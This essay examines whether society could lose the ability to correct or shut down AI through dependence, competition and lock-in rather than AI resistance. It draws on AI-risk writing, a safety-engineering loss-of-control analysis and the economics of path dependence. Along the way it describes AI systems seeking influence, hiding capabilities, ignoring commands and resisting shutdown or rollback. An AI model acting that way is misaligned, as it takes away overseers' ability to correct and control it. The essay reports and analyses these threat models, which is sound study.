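# Whether society could lose the ability to correct AI through dependence, without the AI resisting

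## The arguments that dependence could block correction

The idea that people might keep a harmful machine running because they could no longer live without it is older than modern AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but reluctantly admitted seeing some merit in the reasoning.

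Kaczynski supposes that machines do everything better than people, and that people let the machines make their own decisions. People delegate one decision after another because the machines decide better, while society and its problems grow more complicated. This happens without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. Eventually no person can make the decisions that keep the system running. People then can't switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

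Kaczynski's conclusion doesn't separate two obstacles to stopping the machines: people would lose what the machines supply, and nobody could take over the work. A hospital that schedules its operating rooms with AI might know how to do it by hand but be unwilling to pay for it, or it might have the money but no staff who know how. Money fixes the first problem fairly quickly, but the second lasts until people are trained. Kaczynski also doesn't consider, in this passage, whether people could reduce their dependence gradually or replace a bad machine with a better one. Much of the later argument is about those two options.

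### How much resistance the later versions contain

From 2019 on, writers on AI risk returned to the idea that dependence could keep people from correcting AI, that is, from switching off, replacing or reforming a system that has gone wrong. A standard argument for catastrophic AI risk assumes that advanced AI systems would resist correction. Dependence might make that assumption unnecessary, but most of these writers combined the two, so judging the role of dependence requires separating it from resistance.

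Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a failure in two parts, the first of which involves no scheming AI. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, and much worse at goals that are hard to measure, such as helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. An economy full of such systems drifts toward whatever people can measure. People do get richer for a while, so educated people cannot agree on whether anything has gone wrong, and a state that sharply slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. In the second part, some systems have come to seek influence, and they stop cooperating with existing institutions once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano writes that people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large effort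 to depend less on brittle machines, which might itself be very expensive.

Dependence matters in both parts, but it is never the only obstacle to correction. Even in the first part, the combined optimization of millions of systems pursuing simple goals eventually works against attempts at reform. Two years later, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano separated dependence from resistance more clearly, saying that anyone who wants to roll back the changes has no other options and, separately, that the system "could clearly stop you". Christiano added that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose the rollback, putting the word in quotation marks presumably because most of them would be AI systems. Of these obstacles, only the lack of other options is dependence, while the others are resistance or something close to it.

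Andrew Critch's "production web", from the essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), involves both dependence and resistance. Firms buy software that advises their managers and soon does the managers' jobs. The most automated firms close deals faster than their rivals and begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a web that hardly needs human customers. No system in the story plots anything. Critch calls the dynamic a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues whichever agents carry it out. If one firm is reformed, another takes its place. By the time people are certain that the web is working against them, its facilities are everywhere, people rely on them for basic needs, and they are well defended. If people held back only because of those needs, the story would be about dependence alone, but defending the facilities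 is a form of resistance, even if the defenders are ordinary security guards and company lawyers.

Of these accounts, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies least on AI resisting. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking". Kaczynski was concerned with people's dependence on machines, but this argument centers on how much economies and states depend on people. It holds that these systems have served people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because the systems could not function without human labor and thought. Labor's share of US output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. If human work were no longer needed, people would lose the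 leverage it gives them. Strikes would lose their force, households would have less spending to withhold in a boycott, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to keep its citizens represented.

The literature describes two kinds of dependence, which writers do not always distinguish. In the first, people come to need AI, so stopping it would do them more harm. In the second, institutions no longer need people, so people lose the means to make anyone else stop using AI. Either could block correction without the other. For example, a population might be entirely able to live without AI but have no way to make a government or an industry give it up.

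### The mechanism, step by step

Together, these texts describe a chain in which competition drives AI adoption, the ability to manage without AI decays, systems become so tightly coupled that stopping one quickly disrupts the others, people gain a stake in keeping them, and those with the authority to stop them choose not to. The texts support some of these steps much better than others.

**Adoption.** Christiano, Critch and Kulveit's group all start from competition, and Kulveit and colleagues explain it in the most detail. A firm that keeps strict human oversight makes decisions more slowly than a rival that does not, and may become unable to compete. An AI worker can be copied for the price of computing power and never needs rest. Human labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, while AI labor has few equivalent costs. Investors therefore move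 their money toward AI.

This argument assumes that AI does better by the measures on which firms compete, which is plausible enough for capable systems. It also assumes that oversight costs a firm more than it saves. That is far less obvious in industries where a single error is ruinous, because insurers, courts or frightened customers can put a careless firm at a disadvantage. Finally, it assumes that rivals cannot agree to hold back together, which is a claim about politics more than about AI.

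**Decay of fallback capacity.** Fallback capacity means the skills, staff, tools and procedures that would let people do a task without AI. Skills can fade through disuse once a machine has taken over a task. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the decline can start earlier, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms stop training people, and people stop training themselves, as soon as they expect a task to be automated. The supply of competent humans can therefore shrink before any AI system does the job well, and the shortage then becomes a reason to adopt the AI system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a similar decline, which it calls enfeeblement, in which people who have handed most tasks to machines have little incentive to acquire knowledge or skills. Anyone who proposes shutting down an AI system then has to explain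 who would do its work.

The assumption here is that nobody pays to maintain unused skills. Some institutions do, when the law or a bad experience compels them. Armies, for example, train for wars they hope not to fight. But a firm that maintains a manual backup bears a cost its rivals avoid, so competition reduces fallback capacity as well as oversight. These arguments don't establish how quickly skills fade in practice, which has to be tested by experiment.

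**Coupling.** Kaczynski argued that decisions become too complex for people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang extend this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describing a self-reinforcing dependence in which AI makes the systems around it harder for people to manage, which gives them a reason to hand over more to AI. Christiano describes how such an arrangement fails. After a local shock, a few automated systems go wrong, and their errors push neighboring systems into conditions they weren't trained for, so those fail as well.

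Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw two distinctions. The first is between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off one copy of a system ends the wider activity only if the other parts depend on that copy or someone can interrupt them too. The second is between a shared weakness and a cascade, in which one failure causes others. Several services can fail at once because they share a weakness, so a simultaneous failure does not by itself demonstrate a cascade. Correcting a shared weakness requires variety in models and suppliers, while a cascade requires barriers between systems.

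The step assumes that engineers leave those barriers out. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a distributed network is not inherently uncontrollable, since isolation boundaries and rehearsed shutdown procedures can preserve the ability to intervene. Richard Ngo pointed out a further gap in a comment on Christiano's essay. The world may already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that does not make the event likely. Similarly, the fact that coupling makes failures more damaging is little evidence of how often they will happen.

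**Interests.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing people will spend part of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, and that the resulting laws and attitudes will let them profit more. Because pressure in one domain spreads to others in this way, they doubt that politics could correct the economy, or culture could correct politics. Jedlička, a critic of theirs, gives the most concrete description of who might defend the AI industry. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc in which the industry's owners are allied with workers at AI companies, service firms, infrastructure providers and others whose livelihoods depend on its growth. People who have grown attached to AI companions or caregivers might join them.

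For this to block correction, the winners have to organize better than the losers. They often do when gains are concentrated and losses are spread thin, but mass unemployment would not be a thinly spread loss. The argument also overlooks the difference between defending an industry and defending one of its products. A company whose competitor has deployed a dangerous system has good reason to call for that system's removal.

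### Controllers who see the need and do not act

The most explicit treatment of the last link, in which someone has the authority to stop a system and declines to use it, comes from outside the literature on existential risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method from safety engineering. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a loss of control, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding how that loss could happen. The analyst draws a loop in which a controller sends commands through an actuator to a process, and sensors report back. The analyst then asks how each part of the loop could produce an unsafe result, including by the controller failing to give a command that the situation requires.

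Barrett and colleagues study a version in which a human controls a process that contains an AI system. Most of the ways they find for the process itself to cause a loss of control are familiar: the AI pursues some other goal, hides what it can do, or ignores commands. But in one scenario the failure is entirely the controller's. The human recognizes that the system should be taken offline or its use restricted, but is unwilling to do it. Barrett and colleagues give four kinds of reason for this unwillingness.

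- Economic: the organization relies on the system for revenue or for an edge over competitors.
- Operational: critical infrastructure or services depend on it, so that taking it offline would cause significant disruption.
- Political: powerful stakeholders have invested heavily and resist limits on their returns.
- Psychological: decision-makers have staked money and reputation on the project, which biases them against admitting a problem serious enough to require a shutdown.

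Some of these reasons support the claim that dependence could block correction the way resistance would much more strongly than others. Only the operational reason resembles the collective suicide Kaczynski described. If stopping the system would only reduce a firm's revenue or an investor's return, it would hurt somebody without endangering society, and a government willing to compensate or overrule the losers could go ahead. In the psychological case, a biased controller does not fully see the need to act, but new management might. If financial and psychological reasons account for most refusals, the problem is a hard but familiar one of regulation. If the operational reason accounts for most of them, a change of government would not help much.

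The analysis doesn't show which of these scenarios are common. Barrett and colleagues derived them by reasoning about a diagram, and they tried the framework on an invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. The analysis also excludes interactions between separate systems that contain AI, and it includes regulators and managers above the controller only for their part in setting the safety rules. It therefore leaves out the links between systems that could make a shutdown catastrophic, and the higher authority that could order one anyway.

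Sienicki and Sienicki also connect dependence to the loss of correction, focusing on practical capacity. They write that an organization may keep its legal authority and its physical access to the switch but still find intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. For them, the test is "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", and a nominal right to take the work back is little evidence that it does. They describe the capacity to intervene, without quantifying it, as a function of six things: how well people can locate the process, how well they can observe it, whether somebody has effective authority, whether the relevant parts can be isolated, how much important work depends on the system, and whether independent fallback capacity exists. The list explains how a regulator with full legal power could be nearly helpless. Backup copies of a hazardous process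 keep a service running during a shutdown, but they also make the hazard harder to stop.

The same two authors set a demanding standard for calling dependence an existential danger. Delegation alone does not meet it, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Only a permanent loss of all realistic ways back would count. A country that could do without its AI systems only after a decade of retraining would have a serious problem, but not an existential one. The length of the recovery matters because a harmful system keeps doing harm in the meantime. Few of the texts that argue from dependence try to estimate how long recovery would take.

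### The objection that people would fight back

Every step so far assumes that people go along. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this assumption is where gradual scenarios go wrong, and takes *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk (2025) as representative. Kasirzadeh contrasts an abrupt, decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by AI, with a slow build-up of lesser harms. In Jedlička's summary, she lists manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and violations of rights. These converge and wear down a society's resilience, until a chain of events that a healthier society would have survived causes irreversible collapse. This danger is different from being unable to switch AI off, but it still bears on correction because the institutions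 that would correct AI are among the things that erode.

Jedlička's main charge is that both accounts are technologically deterministic, treating society as passively shaped by technology. Every feedback loop in them reinforces the danger. But societies interpret what is happening to them and act on that interpretation, whether or not it is accurate, much as depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. They also form movements, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI. Displaced professionals may be better able to organize than displaced weavers were.

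Jedlička also expects institutions to differ, with the European Union, China and the United States adopting AI at different speeds and under different rules. This counts against the global and permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. These arguments lead to the "social singularity" of the paper's title, a rupture that people cause by anticipating very powerful AI, possibly before anyone has built it. Widespread fear of losing control over AI could prevent that loss.

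The charge that these scenarios leave out opposition is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask outright whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might not manage to, because economic power shapes the politics and culture that a resistance would have to use. Jedlička acknowledges that they touch on revolt and expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to contain it. But a society whose security apparatus puts down everyone who wants to switch off the AI is very different from one that merely depends on it. If the gradual scenario requires force at this point, either a human elite or the machines must control that force, and the argument no longer rests on dependence alone.

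Jedlička concedes that the historical revolts often had little lasting effect and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Jedlička also accepts that conflict can strengthen the existing order for decades when the authorities suppress it, and that the record of societies escaping earlier technological traps may reflect survivorship bias. On this account, some paths could still end in the disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe. Jedlička widens the range of outcomes but doesn't estimate the probability of any of them.

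The objection is strongest against the steps about interests and refusal. Organized opposition offsets an organized lobby and gives a government a reason to use its authority. The objection also weakens the claim that adoption proceeds evenly everywhere. Uneven adoption is safer in one respect, because a region that adopted late would still have the skills and tools that others had lost. Christiano would reply that such a region falls behind economically and militarily. The objection has almost no effect on the steps about the decay of fallback capacity and the coupling of systems, since a protest movement doesn't keep up the skills of accountants or grid operators.

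How reassuring the critique is therefore depends on when a backlash comes. A backlash can slow or reverse adoption while people can still do the work themselves. Twenty years later, its supporters may win every election and still not dare to switch the AI off, because people can no longer do the work without it. Jedlička gives reasons to expect conflict but says its timing is hard to predict.

### The objection that adoption is slow and institutions adapt

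The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the adoption of those products across the economy. They argue that methods can improve very fast, but adoption is limited by how quickly people, firms and laws change. They expect it to take decades and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite the example of electric motors, from which factories gained little until owners had rebuilt the floor plan and reorganized work around the new source of power. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness, since regulation and the market can punish a firm that releases an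 unsafe product.

If they are right, the adoption step is no longer urgent, and controllers have time to learn when to intervene. People who supervise AI also keep some of the knowledge they would need to replace it, though they can remain competent at supervising a task while losing the ability to do it themselves.

However, slow adoption does not help much with coupling or interests, and the gradual disempowerment argument does not depend on speed. A technology that spreads over forty years gives people forty years to build around it. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels and the combustion engine, which spread slowly but whose effect on the climate became clear only after they were entrenched in economies. Slow adoption prevents entrenchment only if someone uses the time to look for harm and maintain alternatives.

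Sienicki and Sienicki take seriously the optimistic case that institutions would do that. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to deal with their hazards, which shows that institutions can adapt, but not that they will adapt enough in a new case. They can improve every year and still fall behind what they regulate, and keeping pace is not enough if the safeguards were too weak at the start. Institutions can also adapt in the wrong direction. In another scenario from Barrett and colleagues, a regulator introduces safeguards, no accident follows, and everybody takes this as evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary. The rules are removed, and when a failure later occurs, the controls are weaker than they were at the beginning. The engineers' remedy, which is probably right, is to audit the controls on a schedule and review how every change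 affects them.

### The objection that a faulty system could be replaced

The strongest objection is that even if society cannot do without AI, it does not follow that society cannot do without a particular AI system. Correction includes replacement as well as shutdown, and a world that depends heavily on AI will presumably have many systems to choose from. Similarly, people cannot do without food, but a grocer can still quickly take a bad batch off the shelves.

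Carl Shulman made a version of this point in a 2019 comment on Christiano's essay. He considered worlds where AI roughly does what people want but still leads society astray to be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo damage such as manipulation by click-maximizing systems. If they had already lost the power to reverse course, the situation would progress to a near-total loss of control. Either way, people would not stay stuck with mediocre AI merely because they depended on it. Christiano also expected this middle state to be short. In the same exchange, he guessed that there might be something like a year between things going badly wrong and an outright takeover, and his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

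A year is hardly enough time for the processes in the chain, such as schools closing and professions dying out. If Christiano has the timing right, society would have to become dependent on AI systems before the trouble begins, while those systems are still working well.

The replacement argument depends on several conditions. Somebody has to recognize that the system is faulty, and in the first half of Christiano's essay, people cannot agree on that while incomes are rising. The substitute must also be free of the fault. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that fallback capacity counts only if it is sufficiently independent of the failure, and two products built on the same underlying model, or trained on similar data, may not be independent enough. Switching also has costs, which economists have studied in detail for other technologies.

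The reply that would matter most, if it held, comes from Critch's production web. If competition rewards a fault in AI systems, every replacement that survives in the market will have that fault too. A firm could replace its automated manager every month without changing how the web as a whole behaves. Correcting the fault would then require changing the rules under which the products compete. Governments have changed such rules before, including those on pollution and child labor, but they did so while they still relied on the taxes and consent of working people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing so once they no longer relied on them.

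In a later remark, which a reader copied into the discussion under the 2019 essay, Christiano described the catastrophic versions of the essay's first part as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and called power-seeking the main way the problem becomes permanent. On that view, dependence delays correction and makes it harder, but resistance finally prevents it. Kulveit's group holds that no resistance is necessary. For that to be true, competition has to reproduce the same fault in each successor system faster than people can rewrite the rules.

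## What economic models of lock-in imply

Whether people could replace a faulty AI system, or manage without it, depends partly on what the change would cost. Economists have studied this question for older technologies such as typewriters, railways and video recorders since the 1980s. They disagree about how often people get stuck with a bad technology, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as being stuck. A society that keeps a harmful system because nobody can organize the change has failed to correct it, but keeping the system may be sensible if the change would do more damage than the system does.

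### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), first circulated in 1983 as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Half lean toward A and half toward B, but each takes whichever is worth more to them when they buy. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them, because makers and users learn from experience. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

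Douglas Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example of the model. When nobody has adopted either technology, an A-leaning buyer gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and a B-leaning buyer gets the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to the next buyer's payoff from it. At first, all buyers follow their own taste. But once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, its lead adds more than the 2 points by which B-leaning buyers initially prefer B. From then on everyone buys A, and each purchase extends its lead.

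In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the lead changes at random, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses, until one technology locks in. With Puffert's numbers, this takes a little over 400 adoptions on average, and either technology is equally likely to win. A small early advantage helps a lot but doesn't guarantee a win. If technology A began with ten adopters, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 74 percent.

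So far nobody has lost much, because neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case where one is better for everyone. All buyers have the same payoffs, and B starts badly but improves three times as fast as A.

| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

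The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. So does the hundredth buyer, who compares nearly 20 with 4, because B never gets the adoptions it needs in order to improve. The 100 buyers of A receive a total of 1,450, counting in steps of ten, but would have received 1,750 if they had all bought B.

Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in, while a large subsidy can drive the dominant technology out. The table shows how the necessary subsidy grows with delay. A government that favored B from the start could make up the difference for the first twenty buyers at a total cost of about 63, after which B would attract buyers without a subsidy. If it waited until fifty people had bought A, it could still get B adopted, but it would have to subsidize 37 buyers at a total cost of about 207, more than three times as much.

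Two of Arthur's assumptions need changing before his model applies to AI. He assumes that nobody owns either technology, so no company can sell B at a loss to get it started. AI companies own their systems and can cut prices to win a rival's customers, which makes replacing one AI system with another easier than it is in Arthur's model. He also assumes that a technology nobody uses stays as good as it was. That is roughly true of an unpopular AI system, but human skills fade without use. If B is doing the work without AI, its payoff of 4 falls each year, and shutting the AI down becomes harder than it would be under his assumptions.

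### The keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms of his machine jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he spent years rearranging the letters to reduce jamming. By 1880 the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and inventors were introducing rival designs that could not jam. Some of these designs had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

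Touch typing settled the contest between keyboard layouts in QWERTY's favor. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. By 1905 the main makers of jam-free machines were offering QWERTY too, although their machines had no mechanical need for it.

David named three causes. The machine had to match the typist's training, which he called technical interrelatedness. Each new user made the layout cheaper for everyone else to use, an economy of scale. And typists could not recover the effort they had put into learning, which made the investment nearly irreversible. He also noticed that manufacturers could fit a different keyboard cheaply, while typists would have to relearn a skill, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the skills typists already had.

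With AI, too, some switches would probably be easier than others. If a second AI model can do the first one's work through the same software connections, replacing the first is like a manufacturer changing the keyboards it makes, while going back to human work is like retraining the typists. David also explained that firms rarely pay for such retraining because an employee can take a general skill to a competitor. He pointed out that it was the US Navy, not an ordinary employer, that tried retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard in the 1940s. According to David, the Navy found that the typists' extra speed repaid the cost within ten days of full-time work. If that was right, nearly every office in the world could easily have saved money by retraining its typists.

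### Regret, and mistakes worth fixing

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis did not believe that so many people would ignore so large a gain. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they accept that early choices shape later ones, which economists call path dependence, but distinguish three degrees of it based on whether anyone made an avoidable mistake.

- **First degree, no regret.** An early choice has lasting effects, but no other choice would have been better.
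- **Second degree, regret that is not worth remedying.** The choice looks wrong in hindsight, but nobody could have known that at the time, and changing course now would cost more than it would gain.
- **Third degree, an error that people could remedy and do not.** A better option is known and feasible, or once was, and people fail to take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a market failure. They think it is rare because somebody can make money by fixing an error worth fixing. In Arthur's second case, a company that owned B and knew the figures could sell B at a loss to the first buyers and raise the price after B had improved. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 expected buyers, the owner of A could afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting early customers and the owner of B up to 2,090. The second figure should be 1,750 according to the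 table's steps, but the owner of B can outbid the owner of A either way. If nobody knows that B is better, the market can still settle on A, but that is at most second-degree path dependence, because the third degree requires somebody to know that B is better and still fail to profit from it.

The evidence on keyboards mostly supports them. Puffert reports that they showed the experiments favoring Dvorak to be dubious and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent. Puffert accepts their claim that retraining would cost more than it gained, but notes that they never answered David's account of how typing schools made QWERTY dominant. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY and its international variants were efficient answers to the technical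 problems of their day.

A 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan supports the same conclusion. They tested whether participants in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which this happened. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that theorists worry about this danger more than real markets justify. The result should lower estimates of how often lock-in happens by accident, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a laboratory market has no professions that can die out and no industry lobby.

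Puffert's best candidate for a remediable error is British railways' use of small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, a case that involved both a lobby and a coordination problem. Research he cites found that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But mines and other private owners held the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came only after the state had nationalized both the railways and the coal mines. Puffert is unsure that the case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because nobody has worked out whether changing the law sooner would have been worth the trouble.

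Their argument assumes that someone knows about the error, would gain from fixing it, and can pay to fix it. This fits an AI system that fails its own customers, because a competitor can sell them a better one. It fits much less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers or haven't been born yet. The argument would be weaker still in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, because people who had lost their jobs to AI would have little money to pay for its removal.

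David later replied to his critics that judging the importance of path dependence means comparing whole alternative histories, not only their end points. This is surely right for a harmful technology, because removing it after thirty years does not undo the harm it did in that time.

### Harms that appear late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described how a society could come to regret a technology without having been careless. He called the problem the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design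 and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time people understood the pollution, other technologies depended on the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge said that late control is sometimes impossible, but he did not think it always fails. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, with mistakes that people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have neglected his other suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing many small units over a few very large ones. Applied to AI, his advice would mean using several suppliers, limiting how much work any single model does, and keeping some people in practice at the work.

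Croy objects that all of this costs money, and that how much to spend depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge himself says that nobody can know either of these early on. Croy concludes that Collingridge asks for too much, and that it is enough if some of the options under development are easy to correct. This is a fair point about a wholly new technology, but it is weaker once people have some experience of what goes wrong, and Croy agrees that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

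Societies have controlled technology since 1980 better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that industrial democracies have reduced many hazards long after the technologies spread, such as pollution from cars when millions were already on the road. Control has worked best where the way a technology does harm is already familiar, as with exhaust fumes, or where a few competent organizations run the equipment and build precautions into it, as in aviation and nuclear power. It has been harder for capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which describes general-purpose AI well. By the article's standard, late control succeeds only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, a condition that matters even more for AI.

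### When stopping pays

A simple condition brings these ideas together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *h* be the harm an AI system does each year, *b* the benefit it provides each year over the best fallback, *T* the number of years it would otherwise keep running, and *S* the one-off cost of the transition. Stopping pays if

(*h* − *b*) × *T* > *S*

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states essentially the same test for new technologies in general, but with future gains discounted, so a gain next year counts for more than the same gain ten years from now.

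| Situation | *h* | *b* | *T* | *S* | Net gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can still do the work | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Fallback capacity has decayed | 30 | 27 | 10 | 150 | −120 |
| Fallback capacity has decayed, but a sound AI replacement exists | 30 | 2 | 10 | 150 | 130 |

In the first row, the system does 10 more harm than good each year. Stopping it would save 100 over ten years, so a transition that costs 60 is worth making. By the second row, people have lost their skills and firms have thrown out their manual procedures. The system's benefit over the fallback has risen from 20 to 27, but only because the fallback is worse. The transition now costs 150 because people have to rebuild what they lost. The system is as harmful as before, but stopping it would save only 30 over the decade, for a net loss of 120.

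The condition also gives the most harm a society will rationally tolerate before stopping, which is 26 a year in the first row and 42 in the second. Dependence therefore raises the limit on tolerable harm but doesn't remove it.

The third row shows why having a good replacement matters so much. If another AI system does the job almost as well without the fault, the faulty one is worth only 2 more than its best alternative, and switching gains 130 even at the higher transition cost. But if the second system does the same harm, as it would in Critch's production web, society still suffers the 150 after switching.

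In the first row, the savings take six years to cover the cost of the transition, which is longer than most governments go between elections. In the second row, they take fifty years. A decision-maker who discounts the future at 11 percent a year would refuse even the first transition. People with short horizons can therefore leave a harmful system in place even when they calculate correctly.

The same numbers illustrate Croy's objection. If the system proves harmful, a society that kept its fallback capacity can stop using the system and gain 40, while one that let the capacity decay is better off continuing. Keeping the capacity is therefore worth 40 if the harm occurs and nothing if it does not. How much to spend on keeping it depends on the chance of harm, which someone has to estimate before the harm appears. Spending up to 4 in total is worthwhile if the chance is one in ten, and up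 to 20 if it is one in two.

### Ten firms that would all gain by stopping

The calculations so far are for a society that acts as a single decision-maker. Suppose ten equal firms use the system while people can still do the work. Each firm gets a yearly benefit of 2 and would pay 6 for the transition. Each firm's use causes yearly harm of 3, and the ten firms share the total harm equally.

A firm that stops alone gives up 2 a year and avoids only 0.3 of harm. Over ten years it loses 17, plus the 6 it pays for the transition, so it has no reason to stop alone. The other nine gain a total of 27 without stopping. If all ten stop, each gives up 2 a year but avoids 3 of harm, and is 4 better off after ten years, including the cost of the transition.

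This problem is harder to solve than the keyboard one. If nearly every office changed its layout, the last typist would want to change too, so a believable announcement might be enough. In the ten-firm case, the last firm still gains by carrying on, whatever the others have done, so a promise to stop needs enforcement. An ordinary tax could provide it. Each firm would stop if charged more than 2.3 a year, and its use costs the other nine 2.7 a year, so a tax equal to that harm would be enough.

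Tight coupling makes it harder to change first. Puffert describes a similar problem in farming, where some farmers would like to control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from neighboring fields often makes this impossible, so a whole district has to change together. A firm that went back to human staff while its suppliers and customers still traded at machine speed might find that its fallback hardly worked until they changed too. A shock can make everyone change at once when persuasion has failed. The lock-in on farms has sometimes ended when a new pest arrived or the old ones became resistant.

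### Failure to correct, or a reasonable decision

Once fallback capacity has decayed, a government that leaves the AI system running is choosing the better of two bad options, even though the system does more harm than good every year. Any failure came earlier, when the skills were disappearing, so it would be misleading to call this choice a failure to correct. Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as remediable if a feasible improvement existed in the past, even if none exists now. Letting the skills go was an error of that kind if officials knew they were fading and had good reason to expect to need them. If nobody had such a reason, the result is regrettable but not a mistake.

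The ten firms, by contrast, fail to correct in the full sense, because they continue even though they know about the harm and would all gain by stopping.

Real refusals are harder to classify, partly because the person who decides may face different costs from society. In the coal wagon case, the duty to pay compensation made scrapping the wagons more expensive for the railways than for the country. An AI company that opposes a shutdown will likewise count its lost profits as a cost, even if a competitor would earn them instead. If a government accepts the company's figure for *S*, it may reject a shutdown whose benefits to society exceed its costs.

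Comparing total gains and losses also leaves out who loses. Liebowitz and Margolis count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By that standard, it can be reasonable to keep a system that enriches a few companies and injures people who never use it. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe a similar distribution in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a German expert assessment. They list path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harm, and find that the harm falls disproportionately on marginalized communities while a few resource-rich actors collect the benefits. The people who lose could fairly reject a decision that looks reasonable in total.

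### Dependence compared with deliberate resistance

Both dependence and resistance can leave a harmful system running, but they respond very differently to an attempt to stop it.

| | Dependence | Deliberate resistance |
|---|---|---|
| What stands in the way | The losses that stopping would cause | An AI system that acts to stay in use |
| Size of the obstacle | Finite, and people can estimate it | Uncertain, and it grows with the system's abilities |
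| Effect of announcing a stop in advance | People gain time to prepare | The system gains time to prepare |
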